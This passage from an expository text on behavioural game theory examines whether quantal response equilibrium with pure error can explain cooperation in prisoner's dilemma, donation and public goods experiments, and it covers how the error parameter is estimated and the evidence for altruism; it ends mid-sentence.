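Some experiments split m into an internal return, which a contributed token pays to the contributor, and an external return, which it pays to each other group member. The pure-error model predicts that the external return, like b in the donation game, has no effect on contributions, because the cost of contributing a token depends only on the internal return. If altruism is added to the model, both the external return and group size matter.

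An equilibrium model alone does not explain why contributions fall over repeated rounds. Anderson and colleagues suggest that players keep adjusting their contributions towards higher payoffs, subject to random shocks, and report a proof that this process settles at the logit equilibrium from any starting point. First-round contributions usually average about half the endowment, and the equilibrium average is below half when m is below 1, so contributions should fall and then level off above zero. The process leaves out people who contribute early to encourage others, so it suits groups that change every round better than groups that stay together.

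### Predictions to test

The table assumes that players are selfish. Unless otherwise noted, it also assumes that i.i.d. errors are added to payoffs and that λ is the same before and after the change. In public goods games, m is below 1.

| Treatment variable | Predicted effect on cooperation | How far the prediction depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Any prisoner's dilemma with two actions | Always below 50% | Holds in every regular QRE |
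| Higher T − R | Falls | Effect is smaller than for P − S |
| Higher P − S | Falls | Effect is larger than for T − R |
| R and T raised by the same amount | No change | Fails under Luce's rule |
| Higher cost c in the donation game | Falls | Holds for any errors that treat players and actions alike |
| Higher benefit b in the donation game | No change | Fails under Luce's rule |
| All payoffs multiplied by a constant above 1 | Falls | Fails under Luce's rule, or if precision adjusts to the stakes |
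| Higher m in a public goods game | Rises, with the average below half the endowment | Works only through the lower cost of contributing |
| Higher external return, same internal return | No change | Changes if players care about others |
| Larger group, same m | No change | Contributions fall if a larger group means a lower m |
| Larger endowment | Amount rises, percentage falls | Percentage is constant if precision falls in proportion |
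| More error | Rises towards 50%, or half the endowment | Reverses in public goods games with m above 1 |

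## Fitting the error parameter and testing the fit

QRE has no rule for setting λ in advance, so researchers estimate it from the same choices they want to explain. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for QRE unless the estimated λ also fits choices that could have contradicted it.

### Maximum likelihood

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the usual method in 1995, together with the model. The researcher picks a trial value of λ, solves for the equilibrium, and calculates how probable the observed choices would be in that equilibrium. She repeats this for other values and keeps the λ that makes those choices most probable.

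Suppose 20 of 100 people cooperate in a donation game with c = 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability of these data is

20 ln p + 80 ln(1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(λ)).

| Trial λ | Predicted cooperation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −69.3 |
| 1 | 27% | −51.3 |
| 1.39 | 20% | −50.0 |
| 2 | 12% | −52.7 |
| 3 | 5% | −64.9 |

The log-likelihood peaks where p equals the observed 20 percent. This requires exp(λ) = 4, so the estimate is λ = ln 4, or about 1.39.

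The standard error of λ is smaller when the log-likelihood falls more steeply on either side of its peak. With n independent choices, it is 1/(c√(np(1 − p))). Here that is 0.25, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for λ of about 0.90 to 1.88. If ten people had made ten choices each, the formula would probably give too small a standard error, because choices by the same person tend to be alike.

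The model fits these data perfectly, but with a different λ it would have fitted 5 or 45 cooperators just as well. Only a cooperation rate above one half could have contradicted it.

### One λ or one for each treatment

With the same λ, the model predicts that 1 in 17 people, about 6 percent, will cooperate when c = 2. Allowing for the standard error, the predicted range is 2 to 14 percent, so an observed rate outside that range would count against the model.

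Imagine that 20 of another 100 people cooperate at c = 2, so doubling the cost has made no difference. A researcher who fits each treatment separately gets λ = 1.39 at the lower cost and 0.69 at the higher one, and both fits are perfect. The best single λ is 0.86, which predicts 30 percent cooperation at c = 1 and 15 percent at c = 2. She can compare the two approaches with a likelihood-ratio test, which doubles the difference in log-likelihood and here gives 6.6. If a single λ were correct, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so she should reject the single λ.

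Separate fits can hide an even plainer failure. In the pure-error model with additive errors, raising b has no effect on giving. If giving rose from 20 to 40 percent when b rose, separate estimates of the error parameter would be 1.39 and 0.41, and the researcher could report two perfect fits and conclude that people had become noisier. But the model doesn't explain why a larger benefit to somebody else would make people noisier.

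A fit across treatments is therefore informative only if the researcher holds λ constant or specifies beforehand how it should change. If a single λ fits poorly, the assumptions about payoffs, the shape of the errors, or equal precision may be wrong, and the test alone cannot show which.

### Solving for the equilibrium or skipping it

In the donation game the loss from giving is always c, so the researcher doesn't have to work out what players expect of one another. In most games these expectations matter, so she has to compute a new equilibrium for every trial value of λ, which can be slow when there are many players and actions.

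In 2005, Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu used a shortcut to fit λ to auction data. In a QRE, players' beliefs about one another are correct, so the observed choice frequencies are reasonable estimates of those beliefs. The researcher can use these frequencies to calculate expected payoffs, treat the payoffs as fixed, and fit λ as she would for people making decisions alone.

Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, compare the two methods. They give the same estimate if the observed frequencies are an exact equilibrium for some λ. They also agree in two-player linear public goods games, because the cost of contributing does not depend on what the other player does, and the same reasoning covers the donation game. The shortcut is therefore harmless for much of the evidence on cooperation.

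The fit can be very poor in other experiments. Bland and Turocy reanalyse an experiment by Jack Ochs in which people played an unequal version of matching pennies for 52 rounds. The row player earned 4 if both players chose their first action, 1 if both chose their second, and nothing otherwise. The column player earned 1 if the choices differed. In the only Nash equilibrium, row players choose their first action half the time and column players choose theirs a fifth of the time.

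| Rounds | Row players choosing first action | Column players choosing first action | λ from solving for equilibrium | λ from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

For the last four rounds, solving for the equilibrium gives an infinite λ, or perfect precision, while the shortcut gives a λ of zero, or completely random choice. The first estimate is infinite because the observed frequencies are fairly close to the Nash equilibrium. The shortcut treats each group's payoffs as fixed by what the other group actually did. Given those payoffs, both groups chose their better action less than half the time, so no positive λ fits better than random choice.

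The shortcut can also produce false differences in λ between treatments. Bland and Turocy simulated bidders with λ = 16 in two versions of an auction. Solving for the equilibrium gave median estimates of 16.1 and 16.2, while the shortcut gave 12.9 and 15.0. A researcher using the shortcut might wrongly conclude that one version made people noisier.

If a game has several equilibria at the same λ, the researcher has to compare the likelihood at each, and the best fit may not lie on the branch that starts from random choice. The likelihood can also have more than one peak along a single branch, so a search that stops at the first may return the wrong estimate. These problems do not arise when fitting a symmetric logit equilibrium to a prisoner's dilemma, which has only one such equilibrium at each λ.

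Because repeated substitution does not always converge, Bland and Turocy recommend a predictor-corrector method. The computer starts at a known equilibrium, usually random choice at λ = 0, takes a step in the direction of the curve of equilibria, and then corrects the small error the step introduced. It can check for a peak in the likelihood as it goes, with almost no extra computation. They report that this took around 20 minutes for an auction with two bidders, each with 50 possible valuations and 100 possible bids, and they argue that the shortcut is almost never justified for two-player games.

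Gambit, a software package for game theory, includes these methods. Bland and Turocy supply separate code in Python, and *Computing logit Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Bland, 2023) explains a version in R. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes an approximate method that also works when a game has multiple equilibria.

### Whether QRE can fit anything

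Researchers choose the distribution of the errors as well as λ. Haile and colleagues proved that if researchers can choose this distribution freely enough, QRE can match any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every action has a positive probability.

Their proof takes everyone's observed choice frequencies as given, which fixes the expected payoff of every action. It then constructs errors separately for each player, so that the player's noisy response to those payoffs reproduces their observed frequencies. The result is a QRE because each player is responding to what the others actually do.

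The construction is simple in a donation game with c = 1. To produce giving at any rate q, let players value keeping correctly but overvalue giving by some amount a, larger than 1, with probability q. The rest of the time they undervalue it by qa/(1 − q), which makes the average error zero. They give exactly when they overvalue giving, so they give at rate q. (The earlier example of errors that produce 90 percent giving has q = 0.9 and a = 2.)

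With more actions, the proof orders them and makes the errors on each action so much larger than those on the next that the payoffs no longer matter. The player takes the first action in the list with a positive error, or the last action if no earlier action has a positive error. The frequencies are 50, 30 and 20 percent if the error on the first action is positive half the time and the error on the second is positive 60 percent of the time.

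These errors are independent, but their distributions differ between actions. Haile and colleagues show that requiring identical distributions doesn't solve the problem if the errors can depend on one another. In the donation game, suppose the error on keeping is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. The error on giving is 2 higher, or 18 lower when adding 2 would take it above 10. Both errors then have the same distribution, but in 90 percent of cases the error on giving is larger by 2, which is enough to outweigh the cost of giving.

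Goeree and colleagues replied in 2018 that the result is irrelevant in practice, because nearly all applications assume independent and identically distributed errors. They also point out that the objection would apply equally to the logit and probit models that economists use for individual decisions. They add that if an experiment has several treatments, requiring the same version of the model to fit them all restricts it further.

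Both sides are right about the mathematics. The theorem shows that a good fit never supports QRE alone, only QRE combined with assumptions about errors. The reply shows that the usual assumptions can be tested, but how much they rule out depends on the game. In a single prisoner's dilemma they rule out only cooperation rates of one half or more, so "irrelevant" is too strong for the experiments discussed here. Haile and colleagues agree that i.i.d. errors have testable implications and say that their result is not a criticism of QRE itself.

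The two papers differ more over what researchers do. Goeree and colleagues say that researchers normally use the same QRE model for all treatments. Haile and colleagues wrote in 2007 that papers comparing treatments typically estimated a new λ for each one. Both statements can be true if "the same model" means only the same formula, but then the second part of the reply is much weaker.

Haile and colleagues also suggest tests that do not assume logit or i.i.d. errors. The tests allow any error distribution, as long as it stays the same when payoffs change. With two actions, the cooperation rate then cannot fall when the expected payoff from cooperating rises relative to that from defecting, and it cannot change when the difference between the two payoffs stays the same. In the donation game, b does not affect this difference, so errors that could explain 90 percent giving still could not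 explain why giving rises with the benefit to the recipient.

Another of their tests removes some of a player's options. If the errors on the remaining options have the same distribution as before, removing an option should never make players less likely to choose any of the others. Researchers could run this test in a linear public goods game by removing some of the possible contributions, because other people's choices do not affect which contribution pays most. People with stable generous preferences would also pass, so the test checks the model's assumptions about errors, not its assumption that players are selfish.

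### Whether λ stays the same

In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) had students at two Californian universities play 17 different games once each, with a new anonymous partner every time. They estimated λ for each game and then a single λ for all of them. Twelve of the 17 separate estimates agreed reasonably closely, falling between 0.05 and 0.18 per point of payoff. The other five were 0.03, 0.42, 0.98 and, for two games, infinite.

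The single estimate of λ was 0.10. It improved the log-likelihood by 137 points over random choice, while 17 separate estimates improved it by 195. A likelihood-ratio test clearly rejects the single λ (the statistic is 116 and the usual threshold is about 26), although each student played nearly all the games, so the choices were not fully independent. Still, the single λ achieved about 70 percent of the improvement from separate estimates. It seems useful as a rough approximation but unsafe for exact predictions.

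In *The Effect of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity* (2000), Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested how stakes affect play, using games that resembled Ochs's but had payoffs on different scales. If λ is fixed, higher stakes should change play just as a higher λ would, but the experiment gave this prediction little support. Haile and colleagues add that the logit model could not fit the data with one λ for both players, so McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber let λ vary between players. These games offered no way to cooperate, so the result does not automatically carry over to social dilemmas, but it makes a fixed λ harder to defend when stakes differ.

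Haile and colleagues cite further evidence against a constant distribution of errors. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected it in a formal test on auction data in 2002, and Timothy Cason and Stanley Reynolds suggested in a study of bargaining that errors vary with the scale of payoffs. In the traveler's dilemma, however, a single error distribution reproduced how behaviour changed with the bonus.

Practice seems to increase λ, though not always smoothly. In Ochs's experiment, λ fell slightly between the first and second blocks of rounds, then doubled in the third. The estimate for the final block is infinite, but it comes from only four rounds. Rogers and colleagues had participants play a betting game 25 times and estimated a small upward trend in λ, but including the trend improved the log-likelihood by less than two points. If λ does grow with practice, a value estimated from experienced players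 will predict too little error, and hence too little cooperation, among people playing once.

In heterogeneous QRE, each player has their own λ and knows how λ is distributed in the population, but not anyone else's value. Rogers and colleagues found that allowing these differences did not significantly improve the fit in any of the 17 games taken separately, but it did when they fitted all the games together, by about 9 log-likelihood points. The improvement was larger, about 28 points, in a version where players also underestimated others' λ.

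*Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) helps explain why differences between people are hard to detect in a single game. It shows that in a symmetric game with two actions, one λ can exactly reproduce the average behaviour of a mixed population. That λ is lower than the population's average precision, and the gap disappears only as the payoff difference shrinks towards zero.

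Suppose half the people playing a donation game have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 3, an average of 1.75. At c = 1 they give 21 percent of the time, and the fitted λ is 1.31. At c = 2 they give 14 percent of the time, and the fitted λ is 0.93. Fitting λ separately at each cost would make people seem less precise when the cost rose, although nobody's precision changed. Someone who kept the first estimate would predict giving only 7 percent of the time at c = 2 and might wrongly reject error as an explanation.

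Golman advises estimating the response of the whole population from data that cover the full range of payoffs, instead of reusing one λ across games. This would help with experiments that vary the cost of cooperating, but it would not help the pure-error model with experiments that vary only the benefit, because both halves of this population would give exactly as often at b = 10 as at b = 3.

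## Prisoner's dilemma experiments that vary the payoffs

The pure-error model can match the cooperation rate in any single prisoner's dilemma where fewer than half the players cooperate. Experiments that vary the payoffs are a harder test, because the same λ has to fit every game.

### Raising the reward for mutual cooperation

In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each play a prisoner's dilemma once. A player who defected against a cooperator earned $7 and left the cooperator with $1. Two defectors earned $2 each. Two cooperators earned $3, $4, $5 or $6 each, depending on the session.

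The pure-error model predicts that cooperation rises with x, because the payoff difference between cooperating and defecting is

Δ = −1 + p(x − 6).

When x is 6, cooperating costs $1 whatever the other player does. When x is lower, it costs more than that against a cooperator.

| x | Observed cooperation | Expected cost of cooperating at that rate | Pure error | Altruism plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
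| 3 | 23% | $1.69 | 36% | 28% |
| 4 | 34% | $1.68 | 38% | 34% |
| 5 | 51% | $1.51 | 41% | 44% |
| 6 | 60% | $1.00 | 43% | 62% |

The pure-error column uses λ = 0.27 per dollar, the single value that fits best if the four groups were equal in size. It predicts that cooperation rises by 7 percentage points, but the actual rise was 37. No value of λ makes the logit predict a rise of more than about 10 points in this experiment, because a λ large enough to make people respond strongly to x also makes cooperation rare.

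Another error distribution could give a steeper rise, but it would still have to account for the first two rows of the table. Cooperating lowered a player's expected payoff by almost the same amount at x = 3 as at x = 4, because the higher reward came with more cooperators to exploit. Under pure error, people who lose the same amount by cooperating should cooperate equally often, whatever the distribution. The observed rates were 23 and 34 percent. With about 87 people in each group, that difference is only modestly significant, as is the excess of 60 percent over one half. Most of the evidence against pure error here comes from the size of the overall rise.

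In the altruism-plus-error model, each player also values the other's money at α times her own. Cooperating gives the partner x − 1 more dollars if he cooperates and 5 more if he defects, so the payoff difference becomes

Δ = −1 + p(x − 6) + α(5 + p(x − 6)).

The last column of the table uses α = 0.275 and λ = 1.33. This model has two free parameters to fit four cooperation rates, so a better fit was to be expected, but its remaining errors are small enough to be due to chance. Because generosity explains part of the cooperation, the model also implies much less noise, with an estimated precision about five times as high as in the model without generosity.

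Charness and colleagues also asked players to guess how many people had cooperated. Guesses rose with x, as the equilibrium condition requires, and cooperators guessed higher than defectors. Error alone doesn't easily explain the cooperators' higher guesses, because when x is below 6, a player who expects more cooperation loses more by cooperating and should be slightly less likely to do it. But cooperators may have guessed higher only because people assume others are like themselves. Participants with higher cognitive skills also cooperated more, even though they expected less cooperation from others. This is stronger evidence against the error explanation, because if cooperation were mainly miscalculation, we would expect these participants to cooperate less.

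Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs but sometimes rewarded the two players unequally. In one game both players earned $4 from mutual cooperation, while in another the row player still earned $4 but the column player earned $6. The row player's payoffs were identical in the two games, and column players cooperated at nearly the same rate in both (35 and 36 percent), so error alone predicts almost no change in row players' behavior. But row players cooperated significantly less when their partner stood to earn more than they did.

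This result also counts against the simplest kind of altruism, which predicts more cooperation when the partner gains more. Schneider and Shields attribute it to a dislike of unequal outcomes. The column players' behavior is also hard to explain by error alone. Their temptation to defect against a cooperator fell from $3 to $1, and at the λ that fits the equal game, this should have raised their cooperation to about 41 percent.

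### Changing one incentive at a time

Gächter and colleagues varied the gain from mutual cooperation separately from the temptation to defect, T − R, in a set of experiments with 1,993 people. They kept R at 500 points and built eight games from every combination of a high and a low value of three percentages:

- **Risk**, (P − S)/P, is the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a cooperator loses when the other player defects.
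- **Temptation**, (T − R)/T, is the share of the temptation payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator.
- **Efficiency**, (R − P)/R, is the share of the mutual-cooperation payoff that two players lose if both defect.

In the first main study, 162 Nottingham students and 160 online workers played all eight games and saw no results until the end. In the second, 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table gives the payoff differences in points and the cooperation rates in percent.

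| Game | T − R | P − S | R − P | Students | Pure error fitted to students | Online, eight games each | Online, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 300 | 49 | 43 | 59 | 61 |
| 2 | 100 | 180 | 300 | 45 | 40 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 | 300 | 110 | 300 | 36 | 38 | 47 | 59 |
| 4 | 300 | 180 | 300 | 38 | 35 | 40 | 53 |
| 5 | 100 | 220 | 100 | 38 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| 6 | 100 | 360 | 100 | 33 | 32 | 48 | 50 |
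| 7 | 300 | 220 | 100 | 28 | 34 | 45 | 56 |
| 8 | 300 | 360 | 100 | 28 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

A model with only error fits the students' cooperation rates surprisingly well. With a single λ of 0.0027 per point, its predictions are within about 6 percentage points of all eight rates. Someone who saw only these averages might reasonably conclude that error was enough to explain the cooperation.

Among the online workers who played once, cooperation averaged 55 percent and exceeded one half in six of the eight games. Quantal response equilibrium predicts cooperation of at most one half, and with 1,609 people, chance is very unlikely to explain an average that far above the limit. In a preliminary experiment with 62 participants and 15 games, cooperation reached 77 percent in one game.

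The students' individual choices don't fit the model either. Eight percent of them cooperated in all eight games, as did 13 percent of the online workers who played all eight. A selfish player who errs independently each time cooperates less than half the time in each game, and so has less than a 1 in 256 chance of cooperating in all of them. Differences in precision, λ, could explain the 25 percent of students who always defected, but no value of λ explains the consistent cooperators. If the random terms are lasting private tastes instead of independent errors, the same people could cooperate every time, but a lasting taste for cooperating would be hard to tell apart from generosity.

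Gächter and colleagues conclude that efficiency has the most reliable effect. Higher efficiency raised cooperation in the preliminary experiment and in every main sample, by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points in the main studies. Greater temptation reduced cooperation only among people who played several games, and risk had no significant effect anywhere.

Pure error gives R − P no role of its own, but it still predicts some of the efficiency effect. The researchers held risk constant as a percentage, so when they doubled P to lower efficiency, they also doubled P − S in points. Comparing game 2 with game 5, and game 4 with game 7, better isolates the effect of R − P. In each pair T − R is the same and P − S differs by only 40 points, while R − P falls from 300 to 100. At the students' λ, pure error predicts that cooperation falls by less than 2 percentage points. In four of the six comparisons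 across the three samples, cooperation fell by between 7 and 17 percentage points. In the other two, both among online workers facing high temptation, it rose by 3 and 5 percentage points. So people seem to respond to the gain from mutual cooperation, though less clearly when the temptation to defect is large.

Pure error also predicts that an extra point of P − S reduces cooperation more than an extra point of T − R, but the students responded more to T − R. Adding 100 points to T − R lowered their cooperation by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with less than 2 for P − S. T − R also had the larger effect on the online workers who played all eight games. Gächter and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by T. K. Ahn and colleagues, with feedback between games, in which T − R again mattered more than P − S.

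These results change the argument that Arigapudi and colleagues based on Mengel's pooled data, which showed an effect of risk but not of temptation. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 one-shot and randomly matched games in that dataset. When they kept only the 36 true prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff, the estimated effect of risk shrank by more than four fifths and neither incentive was significant. The objection that temptation has no effect therefore looks weak. The size of its effect relative to that of risk is a better objection, though the estimates for risk are imprecise.

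### Raising only the other player's benefit

The donation game allows a sharper test, because experimenters can raise the benefit to the partner without changing the cost of giving. Capraro and Halpern base their objection to QRE on an experiment of this kind that Capraro ran with Jillian Jordan and David Rand. The three researchers gave each of 308 online workers 10 cents and let them transfer any number of cents to a partner. They multiplied each transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, and each worker saw only one multiplier. They excluded another 140 people who answered a question about the payoffs incorrectly.

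Each cent a player transfers costs that player one cent, whatever the multiplier. If transfers were purely errors, modeled with additive random terms, their distribution would therefore be the same in all five groups. It would peak at zero, decline smoothly, and average less than 5 cents.

Over all the groups, 52 percent of people transferred everything, 22 percent transferred nothing and 19 percent transferred half. Only 6 percent chose any of the other eight amounts. If people gave only by error, transferring everything should have been the rarest choice, not the most common. The transfers of half or everything alone brought the average above 6 cents.

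The multiplier also mattered, with the average transfer rising by about a quarter of a cent for each unit added to it. The fitted odds of giving everything were about 2.3 times as high at a multiplier of 10 as at 2, and the odds of giving nothing were about a third as high. The share giving half did not change detectably. Luce's rule could explain some increase, but not an average above half, because each extra cent transferred still lowers the giver's expected payoff and is therefore less likely under the rule.

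The peak at half does not look like noise. When the researchers asked participants to explain their choices, 24 percent of those who gave half mentioned fairness, 22 percent were unsure what their partner would do, 16 percent wanted a compromise between generosity and self-interest, and 15 percent expected their partner to give half. Participants also played a second game, in which they could give money to a stranger who had no decision to make. Those who gave more in one game tended to give more in the other. That correlation alone would be weak evidence against noise, because people who err more would give more in both games.

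Capraro and Halpern object that QRE limits cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to below 50 percent, whereas cooperation came close to 80 percent at a multiplier of 10. That limit applies to a choice between cooperating and defecting, but the 80 percent figure comes from a game with many possible transfers. The objection still holds, because pure error also keeps the average transfer below half of the maximum. Their further claim that a large enough ratio can produce arbitrarily high cooperation goes beyond this evidence.

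They direct the objection at QRE in general, but it applies only when players are selfish. With a weight of α on the partner's money, the payoff difference in a donation game is

Δ = αb − c.

This is positive when α is larger than c/b, and cooperation is then more likely than defection. With α = 0.25, c = 1 and λ = 0.92, the predicted cooperation rate is 39 percent at b = 2 and 80 percent at b = 10. QRE with altruism therefore predicts high cooperation when b/c is high. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that a model in which people care about total earnings and about the worst-off player reproduces all the regularities they list.

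The altruism-plus-error model has more trouble explaining the shape of the distribution. If everyone has the same α, the predicted distribution either rises or falls throughout, so it can peak at zero or at the full 10 cents but not at both. If α varies across people, the model could produce both of those peaks, but not the one at 5 cents, because with linear payoffs each person either prefers one of the extremes or is indifferent between all amounts. The peak at 5 cents would have to come from a rule of thumb or a dislike of unequal contributions.

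### When the second player responds to the first

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover knows what the first mover did, so her beliefs about her partner should not matter. If the first mover has cooperated, the second mover gains T − R by defecting, and the first mover loses R − S. A selfish second mover should ignore R − S, even if she makes mistakes.

Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, first ran this test online with the eight sets of payoffs from the simultaneous study. The 106 online workers and 143 students who finished chose in both roles. The workers chose conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only if the first mover had, 38 percent of the time, and the students 37 percent. Conditional cooperation rose by 4 to 12 percentage points in all eight comparisons in which the first mover's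 loss grew, and fell by 3 to 17 points in all eight in which the second mover's own gain grew. For the first mover's loss, few of the individual comparisons were significant, but the pooled estimates were, except among online workers in the high-efficiency games.

In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, an earlier version with only the online workers, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) interpreted this as evidence of concern for the first mover. That interpretation is less certain because participants chose their responses before they knew the first move. A response to cooperation affected their earnings only if the first mover cooperated, so the expected cost of cooperating in response was q(T − R), where q is the probability that the first mover cooperated.

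A lower S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector, makes cooperating riskier for first movers, so q, the probability that they cooperate, falls. Second movers then give up less expected payoff by mistakenly returning cooperation. A lower S also means they give up more by cooperating after a defection. Both changes make conditional cooperation more common among selfish players who err. Baader and colleagues confirmed with their own QRE analysis that the pure-error model predicts the effects of both the gain and the loss. The test would have been cleaner if second movers had chosen after seeing the first move.

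The second study was designed to distinguish the two explanations. In it, 97 students responded as second movers to cooperation in 64 games, and each estimated q. In 16 of the games T was 400, so a selfish second mover should return cooperation, and second movers did so 97 percent of the time. When T was 1,000, defecting earned 500 points more than cooperating, but second movers still cooperated 20 percent of the time.

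Players made a mistake that lost them 100 points much less often than a supposed mistake that lost them 500. For one logit λ to produce both rates, second movers would have to believe that first movers were about twelve times less likely to cooperate when T was 1,000. Beliefs did vary a great deal between games, so the averages alone don't rule this out.

Baader and colleagues therefore estimated a model for each second mover that used her own stated beliefs. In the model, she puts weight ρ on the first mover's payoff and 1 − ρ on her own. She cooperates when

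q[(T − R) − ρ(T − S)] < Z,

where Z is a normally distributed random term. Its mean can differ from zero, so the model allows a fixed leaning towards cooperation or defection as well as noise.

The model gave sensible estimates for 70 of the 97 people. The average ρ was 0.41, which means valuing the first mover's money at about 70 percent of one's own. ρ was significantly above zero for 64 people. The model could not be fitted to most of the other 27 because a simple rule predicted their choices perfectly. Of these, 12 always took the higher payoff for themselves and 6 always cooperated.

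For the 70 people, a model with selfish preferences and noise predicted 80 percent of choices correctly. Adding concern for the first mover raised this to 89 percent. Predicting each person's more common choice got 67 percent right. The selfish model did worse than the model with concern for the first mover even though it could include a fixed leaning towards cooperation, which pure-error QRE does not allow. Self-interest and noise explain a good deal of what people did, but for about two thirds of all the second movers there was clear evidence that something else also affected their choices.

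The weight differed between the two roles. First movers, who could never earn more than their partners in these games, put an average weight of −0.11 on the second mover's payoff. This resembles the behaviour of Schneider and Shields's row players, who cooperated less when cooperation would have left them behind. An altruism-plus-error model with one α for every situation is therefore probably too simple, even if it improves greatly on pure error.

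### Larger stakes

If λ is fixed, multiplying every payoff by a large enough number should make selfish players stop cooperating. Few prisoner's dilemma experiments test this directly, but the ones already described allow a rough comparison. At the λ of 0.27 per dollar that best fits the game for up to $7, a mistake in the 10-cent transfer game costs too little to matter. Choices there should be almost completely random, with about 73 percent of people giving something other than nothing, half or everything. Only 6 percent did. The participants and procedures differed, but hardly by enough to explain such a gap.

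Schneider and Shields multiplied the payoffs in two of their games by five, raising the largest payoff to $35. Row players again cooperated somewhat more when mutual cooperation gave equal rewards than when it favoured their partner, although the differences were not always significant.

Stakes do matter in some settings. Goeree and colleagues mention experiments with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing sum. When the sums reached thousands of dollars, players ended the game earlier, as selfish players who made fewer errors would. The Nash equilibrium requires ending the game at the first opportunity, but most players still did not.

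In the altruism-plus-error model, higher stakes need not reduce cooperation even if λ is fixed. Suppose giving costs 1 and brings the partner 3, half the players are selfish, and the other half have α = 2/3. At λ = 1, the selfish players give 27 percent of the time and the altruists 73 percent, for an average of 50 percent. If all payoffs are ten times larger, almost no selfish players give and almost all altruists do, so the average is still 50 percent but each person's choices are more consistent. An experimenter could test this by having the same people play several times at each level of stakes. In a different kind of experiment, Laury and Holt found that choices did not become less variable at higher payoffs, which suggests that a fixed λ might fail this test too.

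## Public goods experiments that separate cost from benefit

In the standard public goods game, unlike the donation game, an experimenter can't raise the benefit to others without also lowering the cost of giving. Contributions rise with the marginal per capita return, m, but that could be because mistakes cost less or because generosity does more good.

Experimenters can remove the ambiguity by varying a token's internal return (what its contributor receives) separately from its external return (what each other member receives). Carter, Drainville and Poulin did this in 1992 and found that both returns mattered, but they ran only one session of 20 people for each combination of returns. *Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) reports a larger set of comparisons and fits a model of altruism and error to the results.

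### Ten versions of one game

The participants were 32 undergraduates in Virginia and South Carolina. In each of ten treatments, they chose how many of 25 tokens to keep and how many to contribute. A kept token was worth 5 cents. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor, for a net cost of 3 or 1 cents, and paid each other group member between 2 and 12 cents. Groups had two or four members. Everyone made all ten decisions without learning what anyone else had chosen, so nobody could reward a generous partner or build a reputation. A die roll then determined which decision counted for payment.

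| Cost per token (cents) | Group size | External return (cents) | Total gain to others (cents) | Mean contribution (of 25 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 14.3 |

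People contributed more when giving cost less. In the three comparisons where only the cost changed, from 3 cents to 1, the mean contribution rose from 4.9 to 10.7, from 7.7 to 11.7 and from 10.5 to 14.3. Pure error predicts this increase, but so does altruism, because people who weigh their own loss against other people's gain should give more when the loss is smaller.

The seven treatments with a cost of 1 cent are more revealing, because pure error predicts the same average in all of them, and the actual averages ran from 6.7 to 14.5. In pairs, 22 of the 32 participants contributed more when the external return was 12 cents than when it was 2 cents, 5 contributed less and 5 contributed the same amount. If these differences were only errors, increases and decreases would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than twice in a thousand experiments. However, raising the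 external return in pairs from 4 to 6 cents made no significant difference.

Two of the averages were above 12.5 tokens, half the endowment, which error alone would not predict. But each average has a standard error of about 1.6 tokens, so an excess of 2 tokens could easily be due to chance. The differences between treatments are much less likely to be. However, participants received all ten decisions in one handout, which made the changing returns conspicuous. People who saw only one treatment might respond less to the benefit.

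The data also show that a researcher who varies only m cannot tell whether cost or benefit is responsible for a change in contributions. In a group of four, raising m from 0.4 to 0.8 means raising both the internal and external returns from 2 cents to 4, and the mean contribution then rises from 4.9 to 10.6 tokens. Raising the internal return alone brings it to 10.7, so the lower cost could account for the whole increase. Raising the external return alone, from 2 cents to 6, also increases contributions, to 10.5.

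### Fitting altruism and error together

In the altruism-plus-error model that Goeree and colleagues estimated, a player values her own earnings plus α times the total earnings of the others in her group. Write v for the value of a kept token, m_I for the internal return, m_E for the external return and n for the group size. Each contributed token then changes her utility by

s = −(v − m_I) + α(n − 1)m_E,

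and the probability that she contributes x tokens is proportional to exp(sx/μ). What she expects from the others drops out, as it does in the pure-error model.

The best-fitting values were α = 0.10 and μ = 19 cents, with standard errors of 0.01 and 3 cents. A player with this α would give up at most 10 cents for someone else to receive a dollar. The precision, 1/μ, is about 5.3 per dollar.

Take the group of four in which a token costs 3 cents and brings each of three people 2 cents:

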